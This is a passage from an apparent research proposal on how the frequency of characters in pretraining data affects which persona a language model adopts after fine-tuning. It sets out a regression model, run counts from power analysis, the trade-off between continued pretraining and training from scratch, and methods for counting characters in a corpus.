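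*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to measure how much a character resembles the Assistant. Lu and colleagues had chat models play 275 roles, averaged the activations for each role, and subtracted the mean of these averages from the average for the default Assistant. The result is a direction in the model's activations, and a character's position along it measures the resemblance. To apply this method to a pretrained model, researchers can feed it a chat version's answers, as Lu and colleagues did with Gemma 2 27B. A simpler alternative is the distance between activations with and without a persona prompt, which Zhao and colleagues measured.

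### The equation and the number of runs

With these measurements, researchers could fit the following model across runs:

log odds of adopting the common character = b × log(frequency ratio) + c × E + d × R + e × W

E is the logarithm of the bits needed to detect the rarer character divided by the bits needed to detect the common one. R is how much more the common character resembles the Assistant, and W is how much more reward he earns. Positive values of all three favour the common character. In supervised fine-tuning on a perfectly matched pair, all three are zero and only frequency remains. The odds are then the frequency ratio raised to the power b:

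| b | Adoption of the common character at 10:1 | At 100:1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 91% |
| 0.25 | 64% | 76% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

A b of 1 means that the model's preference matches the counts exactly, as the simplest form of the frequency view implies.

Frequency may make a character easier to extract, in which case including E in the equation would hide part of frequency's effect. Researchers should therefore fit the equation twice. Without E, b measures the total effect of frequency, and with E, it measures roughly the part that does not depend on extractability. If b is large without E but near zero with it, that would suggest that frequency matters because it makes characters easier to extract. The comparison isn't conclusive, since something else about a run could affect both extractability and adoption.

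The test would be more convincing if it also varied the other factors. In some pairs, one man's habits could depend on a condition, such as recommending the train only for journeys of more than an hour, which would make them harder to learn at the same frequency. In others, one man could be dismissive and so less like the Assistant. A reinforcement learning version could reward one man's habits slightly more. It would still need the extractability term, because Cruz and colleagues found that reinforcement learning also favours features that are easier to extract.

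Suppose that each run counts as a single yes or no, depending on which character the model mostly adopts. The number of runs needed to distinguish a true rate p from 50%, with 80% power and a two-sided 5% test, is approximately

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) ÷ (p − 0.5)]²

This gives 27 runs for p = 0.76 (about 30 with an exact test) and nine for p = 0.91. The 100:1 condition would therefore need fewer runs, since a b of 0.5 gives p = 0.91 there, but it also carries the greatest risk that the model never learns the rarer character.

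The 27 models must be pretrained separately if the pretraining seed affects the outcome as much as Yang and Park found. Fine-tuning one pretrained model 27 times would measure that model's tendency precisely but could not show whether frequency caused it. Tice and colleagues paid $35,000 for each model with 6.9 billion parameters, so 27 runs at that price would cost $945,000.

Combining experiments could reduce this. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, ran ten unrelated experiments in a single pretraining run of 210 billion tokens, changing only 1.8% of the text. They reproduced the results of five earlier studies and found negligible interference between experiments. One run could similarly contain ten pairs of characters, each pair with its own shared habit. If r is the correlation between outcomes for pairs in the same run, the number of runs needed becomes

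runs = 27 × (1 + 9r) ÷ 10

This gives 6 runs if r is 0.1, 15 if it is 0.5, and 27 if it is 1, meaning that all the pairs in a run rise and fall together. Nobody knows the value of r for personas, so a pilot study should estimate it first.

A nearly even split across 27 runs would still allow a b of about 0.35, because the 95% confidence interval would extend about 19 points either side of 50%. Ruling out a b as small as 0.1 with yes-or-no outcomes would take roughly 600 runs. If models mix the two characters, using each run's log odds instead would need fewer runs. Detecting a b of 0.5 at 10:1 would then take about six runs if the natural-log odds had a standard deviation of 1 between runs, and about 24 if the standard deviation were 2.

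### Starting from scratch or continuing

Adding the documents to an existing model's last stage of training takes far less compute than pretraining a new one. Banaei and colleagues reran the official 50-billion-token midtraining of OLMo 2 1B with their own documents in place of 0.135% of the tokens. OLMo's developers had already released a run with the same seed and otherwise identical data, so the researchers had to train only one model for the comparison. The average effect of inserting a document grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of repetitions, up to 32, and 89% of that effect remained after the full post-training recipe.

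However, late exposure may not have the same effect as early exposure. Minder and colleagues wrote short first-person reflections that expressed a set of values, attached them to about a tenth of a corpus, and trained one model on them throughout pretraining and another only at the end. Both models learned from the same tokens. After identical post-training, the first followed the values more faithfully and made fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas that the reflections had not covered. Its advantage on the dilemmas was about four percentage points in models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, and 19 points in models with 3 billion parameters trained on 500 billion. The second model resisted jailbreaks at least as well as the first.

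Minder and colleagues also found that the benefits shrank when the post-training data did not match the persona from pretraining. Here, the weather proverb has to link the Assistant to the two advisers. If the model adopts neither man, the link may be too weak, and the result would provide little evidence about frequency.

Continued pretraining has two further drawbacks. First, it gives recent text too much influence. Documents that Banaei and colleagues inserted in the first 4,000 updates kept at most 21% of their measured peak effect by the end of the stage, so copies of each document should be spread evenly across training. Second, all runs from one checkpoint share its pretraining seed, so 27 of them provide only one sample of whatever that seed determined. Continued pretraining is best for a pilot that checks whether models can learn the characters and whether the characters' answers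 are distinct enough to score. The main experiment should pretrain models from scratch, even if that limits them to about a billion parameters.

### How much evidence offsets a tenfold gap

Once the pretrained models exist, fine-tuning many copies of each takes little compute. Researchers could add disambiguating examples that favour the rarer character, one at a time, and record how many it takes before the model adopts the two characters equally often. This would give a number for each pretrained model instead of a yes or no, and would measure the frequency gap by the amount of evidence needed to offset it.

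Each example should favor the rarer character only weakly. If each is ten times as probable under the rarer character, a single example would cancel a tenfold gap even with a b of 1, and the experiment could not distinguish between smaller values. If each is only 1.2 times as probable, Bayes' rule predicts that canceling the gap takes about 13 examples with a b of 1 and about six with a b of 0.5. Warstadt and colleagues used coarser steps. In their models pretrained on a billion words, the grammatical rule began to overtake the superficial one when examples favoring it made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the training set, or 10 to 30 examples in 10,000.

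The 100:1 condition also tests whether the preference follows the logarithm of frequency. If it does, cancelling the preference should take twice as many examples as at 10:1, not ten times as many. The count may not double exactly, since Bigelow and colleagues found that evidence in prompts grows more slowly than the number of examples.

### What each view predicts

| View | Prediction for the experiment | Result that would count heavily against it |
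|---|---|---|
| Frequency | The common character wins in about 76 to 91% of runs at 10:1, and more at 100:1, even when the model knows both well | About 50% at both ratios, with a narrow confidence interval |
| Ease of representation | Frequency stops mattering once both characters are equally extractable, and the harder one loses at 1:1 | The harder character does equally well at 1:1, or frequency matters just as much at equal extractability |
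| Resemblance | The character closer to the Assistant wins at 1:1 and can win when he is ten times rarer | A dismissive adviser does as well as a helpful one at 1:1 |
| Reward | The better-rewarded character wins if the model samples both often enough | The common character remains ahead after long training, although the model samples both and the rarer one earns clearly more |
| No selection of personas | The distinguishing habits do not appear, or appear independently | One man's habits reliably appear together |

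A mixed result is likely. If models adopted the common character more often only when the rarer one appeared in 1,000 documents, that would support ease of representation as the explanation, with frequency as one cause of that ease. If the gap were just as large when the rarer one appeared in 10,000, that would be the first clear support for the frequency view. An average adoption rate of 50% could mean that every model mixed the two characters equally, or that half the models adopted Hobson and half adopted Pratt. The second pattern would suggest that the pretraining seed affects which character a model adopts.

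### A cheaper study of existing models

Researchers could avoid pretraining a model by using one with an open corpus and saved checkpoints, such as OLMo-3. They would choose many pairs of characters in the corpus that share some behaviour, such as a gruff doctor and a kindly one who both refuse to prescribe antibiotics for a cold. They would then count how often each character appears, which is harder than it sounds. After fine-tuning the model on the shared behaviour, they would compare how often it adopts each character with the ratio of the counts.

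Counts can be wrong even for characters with names. Kandpal and colleagues retrieved many irrelevant documents, and they discarded every question with a count of zero because they thought the linking software had probably failed. That is reasonable for trivia, but in a study of rare personas it would remove some of the most informative cases.

Gottesman and colleagues compared search methods on 1,000 entities. At least 97% of the passages their own method retrieved were about the right entity. This share fell to 84% for an exact-name search as the number of results grew, and to 27% for a search that ignored capital letters and included aliases. Name searches can retrieve the wrong passages because a name like "Buffalo" can refer to a city, a football team or an animal. But their method takes a lot of compute. Labelling 3.6 billion tokens took five days on eight high-end processors, and at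 that rate the 4 trillion tokens used to pretrain OLMo 2 would take about 15 years.

A type of character such as the gruff doctor has no fixed name to search for. One option is to have a language model label a sample of documents using a written description, train a small classifier on the labels, and run it on the whole corpus. Minder and colleagues scored about 500 million documents for safety with a classifier, so the scale is feasible. Researchers can then correct the number of flagged documents:

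estimated count = flagged documents × share that are correct ÷ share of true cases found

False alarms are the main problem for rare characters. Suppose a character appears in one document in 100,000, and the classifier finds 80% of these but wrongly flags 0.1% of all other documents. In 100 million documents, it would find 800 true cases among about 100,000 false ones. A researcher who read 1,000 flagged documents would expect only eight true cases, so the estimated number of true cases would have a sampling error of about 35%. A slower, more accurate model could check the flagged documents before the researcher reads them. Researchers could also plant documents of known content in a copy of the corpus to measure how many cases the classifier misses.

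Researchers also have to decide what to count. Ten thousand blog posts by one gruff doctor make up the same number of documents as one post each by 10,000 gruff doctors, but the second set is better evidence that gruff doctors are common. Research on facts suggests counting only passages that show the character in the kind of situation used for fine-tuning. The activity of an internal feature, which Vetter and colleagues measured, is a poor substitute for a count because the feature depends on what the model learned.

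Strategies can be easier to count because some have a recognisable form. Software can separate solutions written as code from those in ordinary language. But telling algebra from trial and error requires a model to classify the solution, and researchers should check the model's labels against human labels separately for each strategy.

If a method misses the same share of both characters, the error cancels in the ratio, but random errors make the effect of frequency look smaller. Suppose the true base-10 log ratios have a standard deviation of 1 across pairs, and each count is typically wrong by a factor of three. The estimated slope would then shrink by about 31%, so a true b of 0.5 would appear as 0.34.

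Common and rare characters also differ in ways that better counting would not remove. Writers may portray famous characters more consistently and in more detail, which would give the model a clearer pattern to learn. Famous characters also appear more often in edited books and encyclopaedias, which developers may repeat during training. Researchers can measure some of these differences, for example by scoring how much a character's behaviour varies between passages. But Wei and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell from observational studies whether a model memorised a sentence because it was repeated or because it was simple. It is similarly hard to separate the effect of a character's frequency from the effects of these other differences.

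Comparing models trained on different corpora is of limited use. Kandpal and colleagues found that the same facts tend to be common across corpora, and the same is probably true of characters. Checkpoints from a single model are more useful. In a well-shuffled corpus, the ratio between two characters' counts stays about the same throughout pretraining while both counts grow. If adoption depends on the ratio, the common character's advantage should be about the same whether researchers fine-tune an early checkpoint or a late one. If it depends on how well the model has learned each character, the advantage should shrink at later checkpoints as the model learns the rarer one about as well. Moskvoretskii and colleagues have already extracted persona vectors from 17 OLMo-3 checkpoints, so researchers could check when each character became available before fine-tuning any checkpoints.
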